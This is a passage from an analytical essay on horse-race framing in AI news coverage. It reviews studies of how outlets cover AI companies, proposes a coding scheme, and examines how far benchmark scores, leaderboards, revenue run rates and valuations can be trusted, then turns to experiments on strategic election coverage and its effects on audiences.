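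Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Coverage of AI rose tenfold, and sentences about AI mentioned danger and risk more often. The study analysed each sentence separately, using "frame" in the linguist's sense of the kind of situation a word calls up. The word "warning", for instance, calls up a speaker and a topic. This method can show that danger appeared more often near the word "AI", but not whether the surrounding story was about a product launch, a lawsuit or a lead in the market.

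In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to state the overall lesson of each of 8,924 articles about AI and reduce it to keywords. The articles were published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles leaned towards lessons about risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation. "Competitiveness" was among the keywords that were less common for North American articles than for those from the other regions.

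Piper and Pearman then compared the articles with 4,000 others that were not mainly about AI. They estimated that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of the region's other articles. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but adjusting for negative tone reduced the gap to 5 points. Much of the caution therefore seems to go with a general habit of reporting news negatively.

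A lesson is still different from a frame. Suppose a story follows two companies hurrying to launch first and ends with the thought that greed makes people careless. The models would record a cautionary lesson, and a coder looking for the horse-race frame would also find it. The low rank of "competitiveness" as a keyword isn't evidence against contest coverage either, because it suggests only that few stories recommended competing.

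João Magalhães and Rik Smit came somewhat closer to contests in their study of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the three newspapers did not simply amplify hype. Their recurring message was that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course uncertain, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers also reported struggles for power, but these were among governments, corporations, experts and citizens, so this too is a different contest from the one between OpenAI and Google.

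Inevitability matters to the argument about caution because, if readers believe that AI will arrive on schedule whatever anybody does, a company that pauses seems only to give up its place. Magalhães and Smit did not test whether readers draw that conclusion. Magalhães criticised journalists for serving the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and argued that they should have given more space to people who call for resistance.

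These findings count against the broad claim that AI news ignores risk, but the narrower claim that horse-race stories ignore it could still be true. A newspaper can rank AI companies on its business page and run an essay about AI's risks in its weekend section, and its coverage would look balanced on average. Testing the narrower claim requires coding each story for both rank and risk.

### How much attention each company gets

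Some researchers have counted coverage of companies without checking whether it was framed as a contest. Xian and colleagues sorted by topic 24,827 English-language articles that 703 outlets published from January 2018 to November 2023. Software grouped the articles into 100 clusters, and the researchers assigned each cluster to a category such as education, regulation and security, or "corporate technological development". That last category could include both an explanation of how a new model works, which uses the issue frame, and a report that the model has beaten a competitor, which uses the horse-race frame.

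Xian and colleagues provide some support for the idea that reporters need events, which the election literature did not test for AI. The number of articles jumped around major AI developments and policy discussions, which confirms that events attract coverage. It doesn't show whether slow-moving harms go unreported between events. Checking that would require an independent list of such harms.

More recent figures on companies come from Carma, which sells media monitoring. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a trade-press story that Carma reposted on its website, describes the firm's report on 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Among AI leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33 percent of the attention and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4 percent. The story includes no coding rules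 or test of coder agreement, so these shares are best treated as rough.

Shares of coverage measure how much attention each company gets, not whether the articles describe a contest. If a newspaper wrote only about OpenAI, the company would have 100 percent of the coverage without any contest being reported. Carma does use the horse-race frame in its own story, where it ranks the companies by share of coverage and writes that Amodei "trails the pack". It also found that positive coverage peaked around model launches, major conferences and large investment announcements, which fits the pattern that Xian and colleagues saw in the number of articles.

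No published content analysis appears to measure separately how often AI news is told as a contest between companies. Roth and Voitl may well be right that it often is, and examples are easy to find, but nobody has reliable figures on how common this is or whether it has become more common since ChatGPT.

### A codebook for the company contest

The missing study would not be hard to design. Aalberg and colleagues published nine coding questions for election news, and the five below adapt them to AI companies. Nobody has tested this version. Coders answer each question yes or no for every story and ignore statements about countries, so the rivalry between the United States and China is not counted.

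| Item | Answer yes if the story, at least once, ... |
|---|---|
| 1. Winner language | says that an AI company is winning, losing, ahead, behind or catching up, or describes AI companies in the language of sports or war |
| 2. Scores | compares AI companies by a number or event, such as a benchmark result, revenue, a valuation, a launch or a hire |
| 3. Strategic motive | explains a company's action by the advantage it hopes to gain |
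| 4. Safety content | names a risk, test or safeguard and gives at least one fact about it, such as what a test covered or found |
| 5. Delay as loss | presents a delay, a pause or a decision not to release as costing a company position, customers or time |

Winner language combines two of the original questions, one about winners and losers and one about sports and war. Scores replace opinion polls. Items 4 and 5 are new, because election researchers had no reason to ask about safety tests or postponed launches. Aalberg and colleagues exempted the word "campaign" from the language of war because election news can hardly avoid it. For AI news, "competitor" and "rival" need the same exemption when they only identify a company.

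Here is an invented paragraph to code:

> Norvane's Tern 3 took first place on two coding benchmarks on Thursday, edging past Pellworth's Beacon. Pellworth had planned to release an update this week but has postponed it until March for further security tests, which leaves Norvane alone at the top through the holidays. Norvane brought its own launch forward by a month to sign up business customers before they set next year's budgets, according to two analysts.

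The phrases "took first place", "edging past" and "alone at the top" are winner language. The benchmarks count as scores. The analysts explain the early launch by the customers it might win, which is a strategic motive. The paragraph also presents Pellworth's delay as a loss, since the only consequence it mentions is that Norvane keeps the lead.

Safety content is harder to code. The paragraph mentions "further security tests" but gives no fact about them, so the answer should be no. One coder might object that the word "security" is already a fact about what the tests cover. The instructions would need an example to settle this, perhaps that "security tests" is too general but "tests of whether the model helps people write malware" is specific enough. If the item asked only whether the story mentioned safety, as the election items do for polls, a passing mention would count as much as three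 paragraphs of findings.

Researchers could use these codes to test both charges against horse-race coverage. To test whether it filters out risk, they could compare stories about the same launches and check whether those with winner language and scores include safety content less often. To test whether it makes caution look like losing, they would need to count only the stories that report a delay. If 20 of 500 stories reported a delay and 15 of those presented it as a loss, the rate would be 75 percent. Dividing by all 500 stories would give only 3 percent.

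As in the election version, a final question would ask which frame dominates the story.

### When coders disagree

The results are worth little if they depend on who did the coding, so researchers have two or more people code the same stories separately and compare the answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that match, but this can mislead when a feature is rare. If two coders read 100 stories and each finds five that present a delay as a loss, with no story picked by both, they still agree on the other 90. Their agreement is 90 percent, even though they did not agree on a single example of what they were looking for.

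Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the amount expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two coders disagreed on 10 percent of the stories, and chance alone would have produced about 9.5 percent disagreement, so their alpha is slightly below zero. If each had found the feature in half of the stories, chance would have produced about 50 percent disagreement, and the same 10 percent would have given an alpha of 0.8.

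Researchers commonly treat coder agreement scores above 0.8 as good. Xian and colleagues reached 0.88 when they assigned clusters of articles to topics, and Vicsek and colleagues generally exceeded 0.8. Zai and colleagues, whose coders had to decide which interpretation of AI a passage offered, reported 0.70 on a related measure after two training sessions and three rounds of test coding. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that coders find it harder to agree on frames than on topics. This is one reason Aalberg and colleagues preferred yes-or-no questions, on which coders usually agree more.

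Software codes articles faster and more consistently than people do, but it can repeat the same error throughout. Zai and colleagues ran an automated analysis on the same newspapers and compared it with their coders' work. The software classified 33 percent of the voices in the debate as politicians, while the human coders classified only 3 percent that way. The software counted any named person or body that was the subject of a sentence as a voice, so it could include a minister who had only visited a laboratory. The results also differed on tone. In articles about progress, the human coders classified most positions as favourable, while the software classified most as unfavourable.

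Language models handle context better, so a study of the company contest would probably use them. Human raters judged samples of the keywords produced by Piper and Pearman's two models, and found 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. Yet the models' lists of the ten most frequent keywords overlapped only modestly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Two models can therefore produce different totals even when their individual answers seem reasonable, so anyone using them to count horse-race stories would have to check a sample by hand.

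## Checks on the scores: benchmarks, revenue, valuations and hiring

Whether the rankings in horse-race stories are right depends on the scores behind them, so counting the stories would not test the rankings. If a company delays a model and drops to second place by less than the measurement error, reporters may describe a loss even though the gap is too small to show that the company is behind.

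### When a two-point lead means little

Suppose model A solves 52 percent of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark and model B solves 50 percent. A solved ten more tasks, but readers want to know which model is better at coding in general. The 500 tasks are only a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have chosen, and another 500 would give somewhat different results.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this error. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.24 points for each model here. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.24² + 2.24²), or about 3.2 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 4 points in B's favour to 8 points in A's. The benchmark would need about 4,800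 tasks for a two-point lead to exceed the margin of error.

Testing both models on the same tasks usually narrows the interval, because models tend to fail the same tasks. An easy sample raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.4, and the interval runs from about −2 to +6. In that case, A would solve about 68 tasks that B failed, and B would solve about 58 that A failed. A fair coin tossed 126 times gives a split at least that uneven about 40 percent of the time.

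The error can also be larger than the simple formula gives. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, so a model that misreads the passage gets several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this on one reading test, the standard error tripled. Models also choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

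Miller shows how this could mislead a reporter by comparing two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Galleon leads on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, and Dreadnought leads on the other two. Only Galleon's lead is larger than its margin of error, but a reporter could still read the results as a 2–1 win for Dreadnought.

### One model, two scores

When a benchmark tests a model as an agent that carries out tasks, the score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and limits how long it can work. Companies choose their own harnesses, so they can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

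In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the benchmark tables that four companies published with new models in one week of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Meta's model scored 75.4 percent, OpenAI's 74.1, Google's 73.7 and Anthropic's 67.4. The four scores did not come from one controlled test, and the companies had taken many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or each other's announcements. A reporter could easily have overlooked this and written that Meta had taken the lead.

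On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3 percent for the same model. Marie thinks a gap this large must come partly from differences in the harness, the scoring or the version of the test. He complains that a company may test its new model with the latest harness and the highest settings, then compare it with older or less carefully tuned results for its rivals. He doesn't object to companies quoting published scores.

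Independent testers have similar problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, finds that even scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare, because testers set up the test and connect to the model differently. The largest source of error is faults in the online services testers use to reach the models, which especially affect newer models. Scores may therefore be least reliable in the week of a launch, when reporters most want them.

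### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by votes instead of by a fixed set of tasks. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Reporters and companies have used the leaderboard widely, partly because visitors keep supplying new questions.

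*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million LMArena contests and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than larger companies' models.

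Choosing the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

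The margins of error on these scores were about 20 points in each direction. With margins that wide, if a company submitted 27 identical copies and picked the one with the highest score, that score would on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed, so it could also have picked one that was better at winning votes. The leaderboard publishes margins of error, and the two identical copies were within each other's, so only a reader who looked at rank alone would have concluded that one was better.

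A company can also train a model to do well on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They saw little benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights had together received about 30 percent. The study does not show how much of this data either company used for training.

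The model on the leaderboard may differ from the one the public can use. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version tuned for conversation, so a story that ranked Llama 4 by that entry would not have ranked the version Meta released.

Private testing may also explain some very quick changes of leader. A Google model reached the top on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead back the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop a new model that fast, so Google was probably testing several at once. They inferred this without seeing Google's records. But a reporter covering each change would have had three stories about the lead in eight days, with little sign that the companies' underlying technology had changed that quickly.

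### How a benchmark wears out

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and scores on it became standard in model launches. OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests, for instance, required a particular function name that did not appear in the problem.

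That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so a new model could legitimately lead by only about 2.7 points.

OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of problems or solutions from memory. The problems come from public code that companies use for training, so models can learn the answers without anyone intending to cheat. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had improved in the previous six months. OpenAI does not attribute all 31 to memory, but if some models had seen more of the answers than others, the ranking would partly reflect that difference.

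OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it had an interest in the outcome. But it published examples that others can check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contained errors. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and other parts of its test in February 2026, so results from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable.

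SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, lasted less than five months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. The company withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe this as a cycle in which someone designs a benchmark to distinguish current models, companies improve their scores until nearly every model does well, and people move on to another benchmark.

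Even a sound test may measure something narrower than readers assume. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes. A low score can also mislead, for example when a company removes dangerous skills from a model.

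Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards publish an audit trail. It would include any faults reviewers found, unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Reporters could then see whether a lead remained on the cleaner tasks.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, how well a model predicts the next word of a text, which OpenAI has used since GPT-3.5. Parekh explains it in the post with the scoreboard. Each company measures it on its own data, so it is much more useful for following one company's progress than for ranking several. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI on Parekh's scoreboard comes from Epoch AI's index of model capability, where both companies' best public models scored about 174.

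### OpenAI's $70 billion that became $50 billion

The revenue figures in AI news are rarely a year's actual sales. Most are annualized revenue, also called a run rate. In *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati define this as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that took in $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it took in almost nothing the month before.

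A fast-growing company's run rate can be far higher than its annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, but by July 2026 its run rate was about $65 billion. Headlines sometimes confuse the two. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), for example, has "annual" in its headline but "annualized" in its text.

Companies also count sales differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 as revenue and the provider's $20 as an expense. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only its own $80 share as revenue. Both companies keep $80, and both methods follow American accounting rules, but Anthropic's revenue from the sale looks 25 percent larger.

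Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned readers about this on 3 September, when Anthropic's run rate was heading past $65 billion and OpenAI's past $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), on the same site, reported that OpenAI's run rate had reached almost $70 billion and that the company "has been catching up" with Anthropic in sales to businesses. It had no note on accounting.

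Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The earlier $70 billion figure counted partner sales in full because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. A source also told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that shares in AI companies fell on the news.

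The scoop's growth figure may have had the same problem. Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70 percent since the start of July, which implies a starting point of about $40 billion. If that earlier number came from OpenAI's usual method, much of the growth came from a change in accounting, since growth from $40 billion to $50 billion would be 25 percent.

On 26 November, Parekh's scoreboard still gave OpenAI's run rate as "headed to" about $70 billion. That choice is more defensible than it looks, because Anthropic's figure includes partner sales in full, and comparing it with OpenAI's $50 billion would have mixed two methods and exaggerated Anthropic's lead. But the opening summary doesn't mention the methods, so a reader who remembered the October correction could not tell whether the $70 billion was a fair comparison, a forecast or an old mistake.

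Parekh counts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power in the company's favour. They may show ambition and the confidence of suppliers, but Anthropic must also pay for them.

### Valuations, and the $81 billion that was also $107 billion

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A few investors agree on a private company's share price in its latest funding round, and the valuation usually stays the same until the next deal. A public company's share price changes as people trade. Parekh's scoreboard compares OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation from its last private round with Anthropic's stock market valuation of about $1.2 trillion. Pejic describes OpenAI's $1.25 trillion as a reduced target, which is weaker evidence than a price somebody has paid.

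Four days after the scoreboard appeared, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent in one day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On a value of $1.2 trillion, a rise of that size is worth about $190 billion, nearly four times the gap between the two companies on the scoreboard. Pejic attributes that week's rise partly to Anthropic's inclusion in a stock index. Funds that follow an index have to buy shares in every company in it, so inclusion can raise a company's value without any change in its models.

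Reports also differ on how much Anthropic raised when it went public on 19 November. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried gives $81 billion. Pejic's $107 billion includes the private placement, a sale of shares directly to chosen investors, which would account for the other $26 billion. Anthropic's run rate on Parekh's scoreboard is also $81 billion, but that figure is a projection of sales to customers rather than money from selling shares.

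### What a new hire shows

Reporters also treat hires as a score. In mid-2025 Meta set up a new AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. That June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta, publicly denied receiving one.

Altman had reasons to make Meta look desperate, and Beyer had reasons to deny that he had moved for money. Even an accurate figure for the offers would have shown only how much Meta wanted these people. A company may pay that much because it is rich and gaining, or because it is behind and cannot attract researchers any other way, so reporters could use the same offers to support either story. The timing fits the second explanation, since Meta began the recruitment about two months after the trouble with Llama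 4.

Single departures are even weaker evidence. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and a tenth of them leave each year, about two leave every week, so a reporter can nearly always find a departure to write about, while the hundreds who stay do not make news. Better evidence would be the number of people moving in each direction between two companies over a year, compared with the size of their research teams. But this would only measure where researchers want to work, which could depend on pay, politics or worries about safety.

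Nobody can tell from Meta's later scores how much the new researchers contributed, because Meta had also spent heavily on computing power by then. By August 2026 Semafor was describing Meta as having "muscled" its way into the leading group, and in September Meta had the highest of the four DeepSWE scores that Marie compared. In December, however, Pejic wrote that Meta's models lacked "clout in the market".

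### What flawed scores can still show

Benchmark scores still have some value. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they helped the field progress anyway. They seem to have helped partly because the ranking of models is more reliable than their exact scores.

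The clearest evidence on whether benchmark rankings hold up comes from image recognition. In 2019 researchers built a new version of ImageNet, a well-known test that uses labelled photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but their order hardly changed, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a stricter check, in which researchers built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main image models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

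*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) found that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory orders, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed better when the researchers first gave every model the same training for each benchmark, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how companies have prepared their models. That preparation may still matter to a buyer who will use a model as it comes, but it makes a single benchmark a poor basis for calling a company the leader.

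A large lead is safer evidence than a small one. On 500 tasks, a 15-point lead far exceeds the 6.2-point margin in the earlier example. A small lead can also become convincing if it recurs. If A led B by an average of two points over ten independent tests of 500 tasks each, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0 to 4 points. But repetition only reduces the effect of luck. If the same company ran all ten tests and gave its own model the better harness, the lead would recur for that reason, so different groups need to design and run the tests. Rankings of companies by safety need the same checks.

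In one small example from Marie's comparison, two models ranked in the same order when a different company tested them. Anthropic's and Meta's scores for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench differed by more than 20 points, but it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in both companies' tables, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's.

The same check leaves Anthropic ahead in the third-quarter revenues that Pejic compared, $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Counting partner sales in full had raised OpenAI's September run rate by about 40 percent, and the same increase would bring its quarterly revenue to $14 billion. Anthropic's earlier lead is less certain. The technology site The Next Web reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion in April 2026, overtaking OpenAI "for the first time". OpenAI's run rate was then $25 billion, so OpenAI was still ahead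 if counting partner sales in full would have added more than 20 percent.

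## Experiments on election news: what contest coverage does to audiences

Even an accurate ranking can make a poor news story if it teaches readers less about the subject than another story would. Researchers have tested this on political news for decades. On average, contest coverage of politics lowers readers' knowledge and raises their cynicism by modest amounts, and there is no good evidence that it keeps them from voting. The finding about knowledge probably applies to AI news better than the one about cynicism, which could even weaken the critics' case.

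### One speech, two versions

In the standard experiment, researchers write two versions of a news story about one event, using the issue frame in one and the strategy frame in the other. They give each participant one version at random and then ask about knowledge or attitudes. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their answers to the story. A survey of ordinary news readers can't as easily show that coverage affected their attitudes, since people who are already cynical may seek out stories about political tactics.

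*Media in the Game of Politics* (De Vreese and Elenbaas, 2008) reports two such experiments in the Netherlands, with 414 and 449 participants. One story covered a speech by the European Union's health commissioner, who wanted to open national health care markets to more competition. The other covered a speech by the justice commissioner, who wanted to share airline passengers' data with the United States. Every version of a story contained the same four paragraphs of facts. In the strategy version, the opening described a charm offensive by a politician for whom "only one thing counts: to win the battle", and an extra paragraph explained the commissioner's arguments as tactics.

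Participants then rated five statements about the commissioner, which gave a cynicism score from 1 to 7. For the health story, the average was 4.12 after the issue version and 4.55 after the strategy version. For the airline story, the averages were 4.20 and 4.53. These differences are about 0.55 and 0.44 standard deviations (effect size d).

Everyone received the same facts, so missing facts cannot explain the gaps. But the questions may exaggerate the effect. One statement was that the proposal was concerned with standing in the polls, and another was that the politician was concerned with winning and popularity. People who had just read the strategy version could agree with both because they believed the article. In a similar experiment by Jackson, strategy stories raised cynicism about the issue in the story among less engaged and less knowledgeable readers, but had little effect on cynicism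 about politics in general.

De Vreese and Elenbaas also tested a version about the commissioner's spin doctors and one about his quarrel with the press. The spin-doctor version raised cynicism about as much as the strategy version did, while the quarrel version had a weaker and less reliable effect. They suggest this was because it described a conflict without attributing a selfish motive to the politician. If so, a story about two AI companies competing for first place might cause less cynicism than one that explains a company's safety promises as marketing.

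### The average across 32 studies

Zoizner's (2021) meta-analysis, *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy*, combined 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents in total. A meta-analysis converts results from different experiments and surveys to a common scale and averages them. Zoizner included unpublished studies, which helps because journals may be more likely to publish studies that found an effect. He counted horse-race and strategy stories together as "strategic coverage", so his averages do not show how much each contributes.

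Strategic coverage increased political cynicism (d = 0.32) and reduced knowledge of the substance of politics (d = −0.31). It also made people judge the news items less favourably (d = −0.22). Zoizner found no evidence that it reduced political participation.

To see how large the loss of knowledge is, suppose that readers take a ten-question quiz on which scores have a standard deviation of two questions. A d of −0.31 means that readers of the strategy version answer about 0.6 fewer questions correctly, on average. Many of them will still outscore readers of the issue version. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that a random reader of the issue version outscores a random reader of the strategy version is

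Φ(0.31/√2) ≈ Φ(0.22) ≈ 0.59,

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The √2 is there because the difference between two random readers varies more than one reader's score does. With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent, so the issue version wins 59 of every 100 such comparisons instead of 50. The figure for cynicism is also about 59 percent, with the strategy reader as the more cynical one.

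The explanation for the loss depends partly on how researchers wrote the stories. If they cut facts to make room for tactics, readers of the strategy version do worse because they never saw some of the answers. If both versions contained the same facts, the tactics must have drawn readers' attention away from them. Both can happen in a newspaper, but an editor could restore missing facts by adding a few paragraphs. De Vreese and Elenbaas, reviewing earlier experiments, thought the loss was more likely to be subtle than overwhelming, and noted that people learn a good deal of substance from the news however reporters frame it.

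According to The Journalist's Resource, Zoizner found that people considered strategic stories less credible and less interesting. This casts doubt on some editors' belief that audiences want contest coverage, although people may click on stories they would rate poorly. The site also describes a study of Sweden's 2010 election, with 4,760 respondents, in which game-framed news lowered trust in all the news media except tabloids.

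Some effects of contest coverage are welcome. *Strategy News Is Good News*, which combines a survey experiment with an analysis of survey data, found that coverage of politicians' strategies reduced people's hostility towards the opposing party.

### Which readers change their minds

Political knowledge might protect readers by giving them other ways to interpret a politician's behaviour, or it might make them more susceptible by helping them grasp a story about tactics. Experiments support both ideas. De Vreese and Elenbaas found stronger effects among more knowledgeable people, but only for the spin-doctor version of the health story and, less clearly, the quarrel version of the airline story. Each result appeared in only one of the two experiments, and the ordinary strategy version affected people about equally regardless of their political knowledge.

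Adriaansen (2011), in *Versatile citizens*, found the opposite pattern in experiments with 451 Amsterdam residents aged 18 to 25 before the 2010 local elections. Participants read a story about policy, strategy or both, and a control group read nothing. Among less knowledgeable participants, cynicism averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale after the strategy story, compared with 3.85 in the control group. The more knowledgeable were no more cynical after reading it. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and splitting them by knowledge left small groups, so the finding needs to be replicated.

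The Amsterdam experiment also found that stories combining strategy with policy did not raise cynicism, even among less knowledgeable participants, so an editor might not have to remove the contest from a story to avoid that harm. Participants who read any of the stories put their chance of voting at about 83 percent on average, compared with 75 percent in the control group, so a strategy story may be better than no story even if it is worse than an issue story in some ways.

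To study real campaigns, researchers compare what the news contained with what its audience thought. *Cynics all around?* (2013) did this for the 2009 European Parliament elections, using a content analysis of 48,892 news items and a survey that twice questioned the same 22,791 people in 21 countries. People who were less aware of the campaign became more cynical. Strategy news affected cynicism in countries with better governance. Perhaps people in badly governed countries already assume that politicians are selfish, so stories about tactics don't change their opinion. Questioning the same people twice lets researchers account for their initial cynicism, but people still chose their own news, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

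### When a forecast makes the result look settled

Most polls in the news report each candidate's share of support. Since 2008, websites and newspapers have increasingly published forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning, which look far more decisive. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). If a candidate polls at 52 percent with a four-point margin of error, reporters would traditionally have called the race a statistical tie, but the same result implies an 84 percent chance of winning the popular vote.

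Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people interpret projected vote shares and chances of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, in which a vote share of 55 percent corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote. People who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6 percent, a landslide. Adding a margin of error to the vote share did not change their judgments. If readers of AI news behave the same way, printing error bars beside benchmark scores may do little to stop them from treating a two-point lead as real.

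Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game to see whether forecasts affect behaviour. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. A vote cost $1 and improved the team's chance of winning, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, both chosen at random by the researchers. When the stated chance was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points away it fell by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

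Nate Silver, whose site FiveThirtyEight published such forecasts, replied that the research should not have been published, because people who saw forecasts were underconfident. The paper contains some evidence of underconfidence, though Gelman wrote that he saw none. Participants who had seen the 87 percent forecast put the candidate's chance of winning at 69.9 percent on average. They therefore underestimated the chance of victory while greatly overestimating its size. Silver's objection is correct about the chance of winning, but it does not refute the finding about the size of the victory or explain why players voted less in the game.

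Oleg Urminsky raised a better objection. In four of his studies with Lucy Shen, which had 854 participants in total, the type of forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Westwood's team answered that people can say they will vote without giving anything up. In the team's own survey, about 93 percent said they would vote, which left little room for a difference, and the effect appeared only in the game, where voting cost money. Urminsky also pointed out that forecasts distort beliefs least when a race is close, which is when a few missing voters could change the result.

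Gelman concluded that both teams had shown that forecasts make people expect lopsided results, but he did not know whether this could swing an election. His caution seems right, because a decision about a dollar in an online game is a poor substitute for the decision to go to a polling station, and Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure voting in an actual election. Their finding also does not contradict Zoizner's, because he reviewed strategic coverage as a whole, while they tested only forecasts, which can make a race look unusually decided.

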